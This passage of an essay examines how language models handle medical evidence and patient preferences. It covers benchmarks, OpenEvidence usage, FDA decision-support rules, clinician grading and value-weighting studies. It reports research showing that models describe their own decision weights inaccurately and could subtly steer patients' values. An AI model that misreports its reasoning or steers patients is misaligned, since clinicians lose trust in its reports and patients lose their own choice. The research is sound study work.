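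The recommendation score of 0.160 is more worrying because models didn't have to name a source for their recommendations. Short answers may partly explain the low score. When the researchers asked two models for more detail, overall scores rose by about 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters, so some models may have lost points for leaving out advice rather than giving bad advice. But GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the shortest answers to the laboratory reports and still had the best recommendation score, 0.246.

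The researchers didn't give the test to doctors, so nobody knows what a good score would be. A busy doctor who answered in three lines might also do badly. The drop in scores from one level to the next could have several causes, because the knowledge questions were multiple-choice, named the guideline and covered different diseases from the laboratory reports. A better-controlled test would use the same rule at all three levels. Still, every model scored above 0.97 on guideline knowledge, so such questions can no longer show which model will handle a patient's results well. Qwen3.8-Max came third on the standardised scenarios and ninth on the laboratory reports.

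Physicians found the application of evidence hard to judge as well. Three senior physicians marked one model's answers to 159 of the reports. Each physician's agreement with the other two (kappa) was between 0.48 and 0.69 for this stage, lower than for any other.

### 271 million questions

Doctors already consult models about their patients on a large scale. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published the first big study of this in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. They analysed about 271 million questions that 952,008 American clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). That is roughly 285 questions per clinician. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Physicians within ten years of graduation used it most, relative to their numbers.

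Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of questions were about clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management. Diagnosis made up 13.9%. Researchers have mostly tested medical models on diagnosis and exam questions (Jeannot, 2026, *OpenEvidence*), so the most common use is one of the least tested.

Between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, depending on the specialty, with emergency medicine the highest. Jena, the study's corresponding author, says doctors often use AI where they lack specific expertise. This is probably true in general, but the 88% may overstate how often emergency doctors do so, because they treat everything from heart attacks to poisonings and broken wrists. The researchers used a language model to sort the questions by topic. If it filed a question about a heart attack under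 cardiology, the question would count as outside the field of an emergency doctor who sees heart attacks every week. The label is stronger evidence of missing expertise when a dermatologist asks about a heart drug.

An editorial by Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross accompanied the study. In Jeannot's summary, they warn that a citation does not validate a model's answer, because the model may have misinterpreted the source or the source may not apply to the patient. The FIB-4 mistake would be an example. They also raise the open question of whether young doctors will learn from these summaries or skip the effort that builds clinical judgement.

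The study has data only on use, not on whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. Those ties would be a serious problem for a claim about accuracy, but they matter less for a count of questions.

### Knowing enough to notice

Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, most of whom used AI every day or several times a week. The trainees usually checked answers against guidelines and other established references, and some opened the sources the model gave or questioned it further. But they repeatedly said they relied on their own knowledge to spot errors. One trainee said that to notice a wrong answer, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge."

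Questions outside a doctor's field are therefore the hardest to check, and they are also where help is most useful. Seven of the 17 thought general practitioners were especially exposed because their work is so broad and they often have no colleague to ask. One said that in hospital you just call the senior physician. Most were confident that the decision remained theirs, but three described cases where an answer had strongly influenced them or nearly had. These interviews show how trainees believe they check answers and don't measure how many errors they miss.

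In the risk-of-bias test described earlier, two clinicians each left more than half of a model's errors uncorrected, but neither changed a correct rating to a wrong one. Needless changes matter more as models improve. Let *a* be the share of the model's answers that are correct, *c* the share of errors that the doctor corrects, and *f* the share of correct answers that the doctor wrongly overrules. Checking improves overall accuracy only if:

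(1 − a) × c > a × f

Suppose the doctor corrects half of the model's errors. If the model is right 90% of the time, the doctor can overrule up to 5.6% of its correct answers before checking adds more errors than it removes. If the model is right 98% of the time, the limit is about 1%. This calculation counts all errors equally, but some are more serious than others, so catching one lethal dose may justify many needless changes.

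Some people have concluded that doctors should stop checking AI's decisions. A Viewpoint in *JAMA* in August 2026 argued that AI will make some medical decisions better than most doctors, and that a doctor working with AI does, or will do, worse than AI alone. The physician Vinay Prasad thinks this is possible and was surprised that anyone would disagree. Others were angry, and The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* collects criticisms, including the news site The Decoder's remark that two of the Viewpoint's authors stood to gain from the future they described. Their interests don't make the argument wrong. By the inequality above, it could hold for a very accurate model and an overconfident doctor, but would fail for a doctor who seldom interferes and knows something about the patient that wasn't in the model's input.

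### The American rule on independent review

US law gives the doctor's ability to check a formal role. Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, and its maker may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Congress exempted some software for clinicians, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains the four conditions, all of which must hold:

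1. The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a test result, a published study or a guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

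The FDA traces the exemption to the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. A single laboratory result counts as information, not as a signal, so a program that reads blood results and calculates a FIB-4 index could meet the first two conditions. Software that advises patients directly fails the third.

The fourth condition is the closest to EBM. FDA recommends telling clinicians which patients the software is for, what information it needs, how the developers built and tested it, and what is missing or unknown about the patient. In one of the agency's examples, a program ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. The doctor gets the full study reports, with a short summary of each study's size, outcomes, randomisation and comparison group, and can see which studies best match the patient. This gives the doctor far more than a linked footnote would, including part of what a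 reviewer would use to judge risk of bias and directness.

A language model may struggle to meet the spirit of this. FDA considers it helpful for a clinician to understand how the software's logic applied to the patient, but, as explained earlier, the paper a model cites may have played no part in producing its sentence. In that case, the doctor can review the paper without seeing what the model based its advice on. This may not matter much for the patient if the paper supports the advice and the doctor reads it.

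FDA doesn't think clinicians can review advice properly in an emergency. They have too little time, and automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated suggestion too much, gets stronger under pressure. FDA therefore plans not to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease, if it meets the other conditions, but to regulate one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA has moved urgency from the third condition to the fourth. This changes little in practice, and FDA still hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical. Covington also criticises the agency's silence on AI and on tools for patients, though the guidance does mention AI, but only as one of several methods a developer might need to describe.

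A weakness of the rule is that it depends on what clinicians are able to review. A doctor with a question outside their field may have every source on the screen and still not know that people over 65 need a different cut-off. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to run usability tests. A useful test would give the intended users answers with planted errors, including correct rules applied to the wrong patients, and count how many errors they found. A developer could run it in an afternoon with a few dozen doctors.

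### Clinicians' opinions as the standard

Evidence-based medicine ranks expert opinion low for good reasons. If a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack from 10% to 8%, a doctor who gives it to 100 patients should expect eight heart attacks instead of ten, but chance alone typically moves that count by about three in either direction. Even a careful doctor could not see the benefit. Doctors also remember striking cases and lose touch with patients who go elsewhere. The medical reversals discussed earlier include many practices that experts had recommended for years.

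Researchers nevertheless often ask clinicians to decide which AI answers are best. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that general models did better than specialised medical tools on standard tests. For the version published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, they added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. According to Spichak (2026), three clinicians from a group of 12 ranked each answer on correctness, completeness, clarity and safety, without knowing which system had written it.

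EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* lists the general models as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and the specialised tools as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The clinicians preferred the general models. They rated the specialised tools about the same as Google's AI Overviews, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026). This was a poor result for products that doctors choose for their medical sources.

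Nadler, of OpenEvidence, objected that the standard tests were contaminated, meaning that models could have seen the questions in training. That is a reasonable objection to the published exam questions, but a much weaker one to the new queries from physicians. UpToDate's owner objected that the sample was small, that others couldn't reproduce the study and that it had no "rigorous clinical reference standard". The last point is the most important, because nobody had established the right answer to each question beforehand. The clinicians compared the answers with each other and with what they knew, so a fluent answer with a subtle error could beat a clumsy one without it.

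Another blinded comparison, Real-POCQi, had the opposite result. OpenEvidence scored highest when 149 physicians graded answers to questions in their own specialty. *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, from iatroX, a competitor of both sides, offers a plausible reason for the conflict. The questions for the *Nature Medicine* study came from doctors using a general model at NYU, while those for Real-POCQi came from OpenEvidence's own users. People learn to phrase questions in a way that suits the tool they use, so each study may have favoured the product that supplied its questions. The studies also chose graders differently, and matching graders to the question's specialty seems clearly better for finding errors.

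The two results are inconsistent in GRADE's terms. There are at least two possible explanations, and these results don't show which is right. Having each team's graders judge answers to the other team's questions would be a fairly easy way to find out.

Ratings can also be generous for reasons unrelated to blinding. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries looked up ten common conditions on OpenEvidence and rated about 88% of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate. These clinicians also wrote the paper, and they knew what they were rating. The paper's comparison between countries is more useful. Searches from the United States fitted management guidelines better than searches from elsewhere. A clinician in Kenya or Uruguay is much better placed to notice this than an American one.

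### Ten scores for one answer

A structured form can make clinicians' judgements more consistent, much as RoB 2 does for people who appraise trials. A team drew on 69 publications and 23 experts to create one called OMNI. *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes its ten domains, which include accuracy, safety, completeness, referencing and recognising uncertainty. Raters score each domain on a four-point scale.

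In the pilot, 15 clinicians rated 250 responses, 200 from AI and 50 from physicians on Reddit, giving 9,600 scores, or nearly four for each domain of each response. Two clinicians gave exactly the same score between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time. Choosing at random on the four-point scale would have led to 25% agreement. When the scores were merged into broader categories, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%, and Gwet's coefficient ranged from 0.49 to 0.80.

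Clinicians can often agree on whether an answer is broadly acceptable, but much less often on how good it is. Their ratings are therefore enough to screen out bad answers, but are a poor basis for ranking two good models whose scores differ by a few tenths of a point, unless many clinicians rate each answer and the differences between raters average out.

Averaging scores doesn't correct errors that all the raters share. If none of them knows the FIB-4 cut-off for older people, fifteen high scores for accuracy are no better than one. Cochrane reviewers disagree about risk of bias too, but others can check their answers against the paper they assessed, whereas an accuracy score of 3 usually gives others nothing specific to check.

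### Where no trial exists

Expert opinion ranks low as evidence that a treatment works when better evidence is available, but often it isn't. Rare diseases may have too few patients for a trial. Trials often exclude people who are pregnant, very old or ill with several diseases at once, and doctors have to treat them anyway. If an old man with kidney failure needs a drug that researchers tested only in people with healthy kidneys, someone must work out whether the drug will build up in his blood and whether the likely benefit is worth that risk. No trial will be finished in time to settle this, and refusing to judge would also be a decision about his treatment.

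Experience can be strong evidence when an effect is large enough. Before insulin, children with type 1 diabetes nearly always died, usually within a couple of years. Doctors who saw the first dying children recover didn't need a control group, because nothing but insulin could plausibly explain the recoveries. The benefit of the heart drug in the earlier example is too small for one doctor to distinguish from chance variation among their own patients. An expert who says that a treatment works should therefore be able to say what they saw, in how many patients, and what would have happened without the treatment.

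The FDA similarly accepts an expert panel or a meta-analysis as a possible basis for software's recommendations, and accepts consensus documents as sources, as long as the clinician can see what a recommendation is based on.

Much of what clinicians check in a model's output is specific to one patient and one place, such as whether the patient resembles the people in a trial, whether a blood result is a laboratory error and whether the clinic stocks the drug. Published research can inform these judgements but can't settle them, and a specialist who has seen hundreds of similar patients has an advantage. It would make sense to use clinicians' judgement as the standard for these questions and systematic reviews as the standard for how well a treatment works, rather than relying on a single overall preference, which mixes the two.

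Med Evidence Bench shows one way to do this. Its answer key depends on the judgement of 14 clinicians, but they had to write down each expected step, attach the passage that supported it and confirm that the passage applied to that patient's age, condition and type of test. They also had to match their wording to the certainty of the evidence, so "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" counted as different claims. If two specialists disagree about scanning the 70-year-old's liver, a record like this lets a third see whether they disagree about what the guideline means or about how to weigh the patient's circumstances.

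## Patient preferences: one body of evidence, two recommendations

Two people can have the same illness, the same risks and the same trials behind their treatment, and still be right to choose differently. Suppose an invented drug prevents three strokes and causes one major bleed for every 100 people who take it. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke, and a trial that counts strokes and bleeds can't settle that. If a patient considers one bleed as bad as *w* strokes, then:

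net benefit per 100 patients, counted in strokes = 3 − w

The drug is right for this patient if *w* is below 3 and wrong if it is above. A woman whose father lost his speech after a stroke might put *w* at 0.5, which gives a net benefit of 2.5 strokes. A man whose brother died of a bleed might put it at 4, and for him the drug does more harm than good. The evidence supports "take it" for her and "don't take it" for him equally well, because both recommendations rest on the same two numbers, three strokes prevented and one bleed caused. A citation check can confirm those numbers, but it can't show which recommendation is right for a given patient.

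More research helps only some patients. The threshold for *w* is the number of strokes prevented divided by the number of bleeds caused. If the trials were compatible with two to four strokes prevented for each bleed caused, the threshold would lie between 2 and 4. A larger trial might then change the right choice for someone whose *w* is 2.5, but not for the woman whose *w* is 0.5.

### How guideline panels leave room for preferences

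In GRADE, a strong recommendation means that nearly all well-informed patients would make the same choice, and a conditional one means that many would not, even if the evidence is highly certain.

In the GRADE Working Group's evidence-to-decision framework, a panel moves from evidence to advice by answering a fixed list of questions and recording its judgement and reasons for each. The questions cover how serious the problem is, how large the benefits and harms are, how certain the evidence is, how patients value the main outcomes, and which way the balance falls. Others cover cost, fairness, acceptability and feasibility. For the invented drug, the panel would look for surveys asking people to compare strokes with bleeds. If nearly everyone put *w* below 1, a strong recommendation could be reasonable. If answers ran from 0.5 to 4, the recommendation should be conditional, even though the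 evidence about the drug would be the same.

In *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022), the US Preventive Services Task Force considered healthy people aged 40 to 59 with at least a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years and no increased risk of bleeding. In pooled trials, low-dose aspirin lowered the odds of a nonfatal heart attack and of a nonfatal stroke caused by a clot by 12% each. It raised the odds of major bleeding in the stomach or gut by 58% and of bleeding inside the skull by 31%. The Task Force left the decision to the individual. People who care more about avoiding heart attacks and strokes may choose to start, and those who care more about bleeding, or don't want to take a pill every day, may choose not to.

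The threshold depends on the patient's risks and preferences as well as the percentages. At a ten-year risk of 10%, a 12% reduction prevents about one heart attack or stroke per 100 people. If two of those 100 would have had a major bleed without aspirin, taking it adds roughly one more. If only one in 200 would have, it adds about 0.3 per 100. The doctor has to estimate the bleeding risk, and the patient has to decide how much a bleed matters.

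This recommendation has a grade of C. PcMed Project's *USPSTF Recommendations* explains that a C means offering the treatment selectively, according to professional judgement and patient preferences. The Task Force had moderate certainty that the net benefit was small. Tayebi Arasteh's answer key for grading claims converted every C to "low" evidence, so it would have mislabelled this recommendation.

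Even a rating of "small net benefit" depends partly on value judgments. The Task Force relied in part on a model that counted quality-adjusted life-years, which weight each year of life by how good the person's health is. These weights usually come from surveys, so they reflect average preferences. Panel members also judge what counts as small. Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee* (2026) reports that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. named eight members to the 16-seat panel in September 2026. New members could change a grade without any new trial by weighing the same results differently.

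Patients normally weigh the options for themselves in shared decision-making. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) describes this as a process where patient and professional recognise that a decision is needed, compare reasonable options, discuss the consequences that matter and agree on a plan. A model that goes straight from the evidence to "you should take it" skips most of these steps.

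### The growth hormone letters

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) includes an early demonstration with a language model. The demonstration used the case of a 14-year-old boy whose height had always been at the 10th percentile, so about nine in ten boys his age were taller. In a stimulation test, his growth hormone peaked at 8 nanograms per millilitre. American doctors usually look for a peak above 10, while many other countries accept one above 7. He had no known mutation or disease that would explain his height, and his bones were not immature for his age.

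The researchers gave GPT-4 these facts in three separate sessions. As a paediatric endocrinologist, it wrote to the boy's insurer requesting approval for growth hormone and strongly recommending starting soon. As the insurer, it wrote a refusal saying the evidence didn't show a clear medical necessity. As the boy's parents, it wrote him an affectionate letter advising against treatment.

The doctor's prompt, as published, asked GPT-4 for a letter "seeking treatment approval", though Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) retells the case as if the model had been free to assess it from the doctor's perspective. The parents' prompt asked for a letter discouraging treatment, and only the insurer's prompt left the conclusion to the model. A human assistant with the same instructions would have written much the same letters, so the case shows that GPT-4 would argue for whoever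 instructed it, but not what it would have advised if the boy had simply asked.

In the letters, GPT-4 presented a disagreement about values as a disagreement about medicine. In the doctor's letter, it described the 10th percentile as a "significant and persistent deviation" and treatment as in line with guidelines. In the insurer's letter, it described refusal as in line with standard practice. A citation check could catch some of this, but it would be less useful for the hormone level, because one source would support calling 8 too low and another calling it normal. No source could establish whether two years of daily injections are worth it for perhaps two centimetres. Yu and colleagues suggest that the boy might think so even if his doctor or the insurer did not.

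Isaac Kohane, who co-wrote the paper, later tested whether language models would prioritize patients as he did. He decided which patient should come first in each of 200 simulated pairs, then gave GPT-4, Gemini and Claude the same choices. According to Harvard Magazine, all three did well on the straightforward pairs but matched his decisions much less often on the difficult ones. Showing them examples of his decisions brought GPT-4 closer to his choices but moved Claude further away. Because the only standard was one doctor's judgment, a disagreement may reflect his values as much as a model's mistake.

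### Do models follow what patients want?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, came closest to testing *w*. They used diagnosis, where the trade-off is between missing a disease and diagnosing one that isn't there. If a missed case is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, and there is no option to wait, a doctor should diagnose the disease when:

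probability of disease > 1 / (1 + r)

The threshold is 50% when *r* is 1 and 20% when *r* is 4. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort) on cases of heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each case, the model estimated the probability of disease and separately chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers then calculated which weights best explained the choices.

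The models described their own weights inaccurately. The weights they gave when asked in general terms predicted 24% to 58% of their decisions. The calculated weights predicted 61% to 82%, although they had the advantage of being fitted to those same decisions. When the researchers told the models which weights to use, the choices usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5's choices moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings at high effort and 25% at minimal effort.

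So if a model writes that it counted a bleed as twice as bad as a stroke, that is poor evidence that it did. The obvious remedy is to have the model only find the three strokes and the one bleed, while the patient supplies *w* and an ordinary program does the subtraction.

Most patients express their preferences in words rather than numbers. They say that quality of life matters more to them than length of life, or that they can't afford much. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, added statements like these to two cases, a patient on chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort. Each case had 13 versions, 12 with different statements and one with no stated preference. Four models answered each version once, giving 104 answers, and rated how aggressive their own recommendations were on a scale from 1 to 5.

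| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift, as a share of the largest possible | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 27% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 18% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 16% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 13% | 63% |

Every model always acknowledged the patient's values, but the ratings moved by only about 0.5 to 1 point. (The paper also describes these shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which contradicts its other figures.) Basu concludes that a reassuring mention of the patient's wishes can hide the fact that the advice has hardly changed.

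That is a reasonable worry, but the experiment can't show that the shifts were too small. Someone with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever they value. Claude and Gemini started at 2.0 on average, so a cautious patient could lower their ratings by only about one point on a scale that nominally spans four. Nobody checked the models' ratings against a clinician's.

Basu also tried six prompts meant to help GPT-5.2 on the heart case. Making it list the patient's values first slightly reduced the shift. Making it score each treatment option against those values raised the share of shifts in the expected direction from 50% to 63%, a difference of one statement out of eight.

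Larger differences between models appear in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, by Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026). They wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go home. Twenty-five American physicians chose once for each case, and 12 models each chose ten times per case. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases.

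This comparison is slightly unfair, since one physician asked ten times would probably repeat the same answer too. But a single popular model could give the same advice to millions of people, while a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can find another doctor.

To work out each model's priorities, the researchers labelled which options promoted or violated four values: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. They then estimated how much each value affected the choices. Eight of the 12 models fell within the physicians' range. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

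The exact percentages are uncertain. When other physicians redid the labels, the top-ranked value changed for six of the 12 models, although largely the same models remained furthest from the physicians. The models were also judged against what doctors would do, and the panel of doctors was small and came mainly from academic hospitals. Patients might put more weight on their own wishes than the doctors or the models did.

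None of these three experiments tested whether a model would ask about the patient's preferences. Basu attached the preference to the case, Yamin and colleagues supplied the weights, and Chandak and colleagues stated the patient's wishes and designed the cases to make the decision hard to put off. In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, GPT-4 produced conversations in which a doctor helps a patient with breast cancer work out her values. But it wrote both sides, so it never had to respond to a patient who was confused, silent or in a hurry. A better test would use a simulated patient who has a strong preference but reveals it only if asked, and would measure how often the model asks before making a recommendation.

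### Bringing preferences out, or putting them in

Models could help with patient preferences even if they weigh them badly. *Fast information and slow evidence in the large language models era* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can gather scattered information on what patients care about and condense it for researchers and clinicians, but that people should still do the weighing. Its example is eye screening for people with diabetes. More frequent visits catch more disease, but they also take time and cause worry, and trials rarely record how patients feel about those burdens.

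A model could also take a patient through the methods that decision analysts have used for decades. In a time trade-off, the patient says how many years in good health would be as good as, for example, ten years with the effects of a stroke. If the answer is six, life after a stroke is worth 0.6 of a healthy life to that patient, a loss of 0.4. If nine healthy years would match ten years with the effects of a bleed, the loss is 0.1. Assuming that the effects last equally long:

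w = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

The drug's net benefit is then 2.75 strokes per 100 people. Few doctors have time to go through this in an appointment, but a model could do it slowly the evening before.

The objection is that many patients don't arrive with a *w*. They form one while someone explains the options, and the explanation influences it. Basu quotes a warning by Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that models could interfere with this process by "subtly steering patients toward certain value hierarchies". If a model describes the stroke vividly and the bleed in half a sentence, the patient will tend to give a low *w* and will believe it reflects their own values.

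Doctors do this too, so it is a reason to check how models present the choice rather than to keep them out of the conversation. In *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema* (2026), health professionals rated ChatGPT's advice on lymphedema, a condition that causes chronic swelling. Patients need to know what would happen without treatment to decide whether to decline it, but ChatGPT's explanations of this averaged only 3.5, compared with 6.8 for its explanations of the benefits of treatment.

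### What a check could require

The first requirement could be to mark which sentences are findings and which are value judgements. An answer about the invented drug might come out like this:

| Sentence in the answer | Type | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "It prevents three strokes per 100 people." | Finding | Read the source and rate the certainty |
| "It causes one major bleed per 100 people." | Finding | The same |
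| "Most people fear a stroke more than a bleed." | Finding about preferences | Look for a survey of similar patients |
| "The benefits outweigh the risks." | Value judgement | Ask for whom, and add "if *w* is below 3" |
| "You should take it." | Recommendation | Ask whether the model knew this patient's preferences |

The third sentence is easy to misuse because it could be true and well sourced and still give no information about the man whose brother died of a bleed.

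Software can probably do much of the marking. Chandak and colleagues had a language model label which of the four values each sentence of an answer concerned, and two reviewers judged the labels justified for about 86% of the 1,119 sentences they examined. Separating findings from value judgements is a somewhat different task, and terms such as "safe", "acceptable" and "only a small risk" express a finding and a value judgement at once.

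Marking the sentences in an answer can't show that it leaves out the bleeds. A check should therefore also require the answer to give the main benefits and harms as numbers per 100 people over the same period, and to include the option of doing nothing.

Mentioning the patient's values shouldn't be enough for a model. Qi and Pan (2026), in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, scored treatment advice partly on "value sensitivity", meaning whether the answer engaged with the patient's values, trade-offs and circumstances. All of Basu's models might have passed that measure while barely changing their recommendations.

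Another proposal is to label the model itself. Kohane and colleagues suggest a "Values In the Model" label based on how a system handles a library of value-laden cases. The reason, according to University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, is that some tools may favour saving money, and others patient autonomy or aggressive treatment. *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* adds that a model's choices could match those of most insurers but not those of most patients. The label would help a hospital choose between products, but it would be less useful to an individual patient, whose preferences may differ from any majority. It would also need updating with every new version of the model.

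Developers can test for the growth hormone problem more directly by running the same case several times and changing only one thing. Changing the party from doctor to insurer should leave the findings the same, including the ones that don't help that party's argument. Changing the patient's preference should change the recommendation for the stroke drug, where the right choice depends on *w*, but not for a treatment with serious harms and no benefit, which no preference about strokes and bleeds would justify.

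## The status of a model's output, and trials of the model itself

The checks described so far break a model's answer into claims and compare them with research or with a patient's circumstances. Some researchers object that an answer doesn't become evidence by passing these checks. Another view is that a model should be tested like a drug, by whether patients do better with it, rather than by checking individual sentences.

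### Data, information and evidence

Wu and colleagues, the eye specialists who proposed using models to gather patients' preferences, argue that a model's output is information and becomes evidence only after someone appraises it. They sort medical knowledge into four levels, using the example of screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes.

- Data: photographs of the retina, blood sugar results and the number of years a patient has had diabetes
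- Information: a diagnosis that a person or a program makes after finding small bleeds in a photograph
- Evidence: studies of how often people with diabetes develop retinopathy, and trials showing that early detection and treatment protect sight
- Practice: a recommendation, based on many such studies, that adults with diabetes have regular eye examinations

Suppose a model writes that a patient with early, stable retinopathy can wait two years for the next examination, and cites three studies. Wu and colleagues would treat this only as information until someone has judged whether the studies were sound, whether their patients resembled this one, and how the advice fits the patient's values and the clinic's resources. They would let a model search, sort abstracts, extract results and put them in a table. People would do the appraisal, and the system would have to enforce that step rather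 than just recommend it. They worry that a draft that has been through most stages of a review looks finished even if nobody has appraised anything.

They accept that doctors often have to act on information alone. Good evidence supports yearly screening in advanced retinopathy, but there is much less on how often to examine people with early, stable disease who take newer drugs. In the second case, a model's answer that shows where evidence is lacking may be more honest than a smooth one.

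Qi and Pan, of Peking University, make stronger claims. They gave ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash three tasks, once for a class of heart failure drugs and once for a class of cancer drugs. Each model had to name the key trials, combine the results of five trials and advise one patient. The researchers used simple prompts and no search or statistics tools. They concluded that models used this way have three failings:

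- Disembodiment: the model handles words about patients without any contact with patients.
- Deinstitutionalization: the model imitates the language of a systematic review but takes no part in the shared procedures, such as GRADE, that give a review its authority.
- Depragmatization: the model gives advice without anyone taking responsibility for the reasoning.

### What models are, or how well they perform

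DeepSeek mixed up the results for two groups of heart patients, whose hazard ratios (the rate of events with a treatment relative to the rate without it) were 0.78 and 0.79. Qi and Pan attribute this to the model's lack of contact with bodies, but the evidence for that explanation is slight. A tired doctor could make the same mistake, and a statistician could avoid it without ever having met a patient.

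Most of the other failures also look like faults of particular software. When combining the heart trials, DeepSeek got 58 of 82 figures right and could use only three of the five papers. ChatGPT got all 48 of its figures right but skipped the comparison of subgroups, and Gemini extracted nothing from any paper. Better document handling and a statistics program would fix much of this. Qi and Pan say that their findings don't cover systems with such tools, so they are weak evidence about language models in general.

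Wu and colleagues mix the two kinds of claim. They write that current systems can't reliably appraise evidence, citing risk-of-bias results like those described earlier, and that appraisal should remain human "regardless of how capable" the systems become. If a model rated a thousand new trials as well as the best review teams, the first reason for keeping people in charge would disappear. The remaining reason would mainly be responsibility, since an injured patient can hold a doctor, a hospital or a company to account, but not a model.

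This is a good reason to name a responsible person, but that person need not repeat the work. The director of a hospital laboratory is responsible for thousands of blood results without redoing them, because the laboratory has tested its machines. Some eye screening already works this way. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs and decides whether to refer the patient, without a doctor interpreting the images. The agency relied on a study of 900 people with diabetes that compared the program's results with those of expert graders. In the scheme of Wu and colleagues, each result is only information, but a clinic can act on it because researchers have appraised the program.

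A summary of trials contains no new patients, so it can't add to the evidence it summarises, however good the model that wrote it. But the same is true of a Cochrane review, which EBM ranks highly because the reviewers follow a published method and leave a record that others can check. A system that used a model could also follow a published method and leave such a record.

### Unexplained treatments

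In the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019, the philosopher Alex London argued that medical AI should be judged by its results. He was writing about machine learning systems for tasks such as diagnosis, before chatbots were in wide use. Critics had argued that doctors shouldn't rely on a system whose decisions nobody could explain. London replied that doctors have always relied on treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. A convincing explanation can also be wrong, as many medical reversals show. London therefore put tested accuracy ahead of explanation and wanted regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which it had proved reliable.

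If trials showed that fewer patients died in hospitals that used a language model, by this reasoning a hospital could sensibly adopt it even if nobody could trace every sentence it wrote to a source.

Another kind of AI has already passed such a test. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients. A program analysed each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the doctor if the patient was at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group had died, against 4.3% of the others, or about one fewer death for every 143 patients. The benefit was mainly among patients the program had classed as high risk, as one would expect if the warnings caused it. Doctors did not need to know what the program had found in the recording.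 But this program takes one kind of input and makes one kind of prediction, so it resembles a drug much more than a chatbot does.

### Trials in clinics and hospitals

Most studies of medical language models don't involve patients. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* cites a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT in mental health, of which 83% had no human participants and only three were controlled trials.

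The best-studied case is AI Consult, a tool built by Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, provide most of the care there. As they fill in a patient's record, AI Consult sends it to GPT-4o with a prompt that includes a summary of relevant guidelines. It then shows a green mark for no concerns, a yellow bell for advice to read, or a red alert that stays on the screen until the officer acknowledges it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analyses 39,849 visits from early 2025, when Penda had randomly given half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had access.

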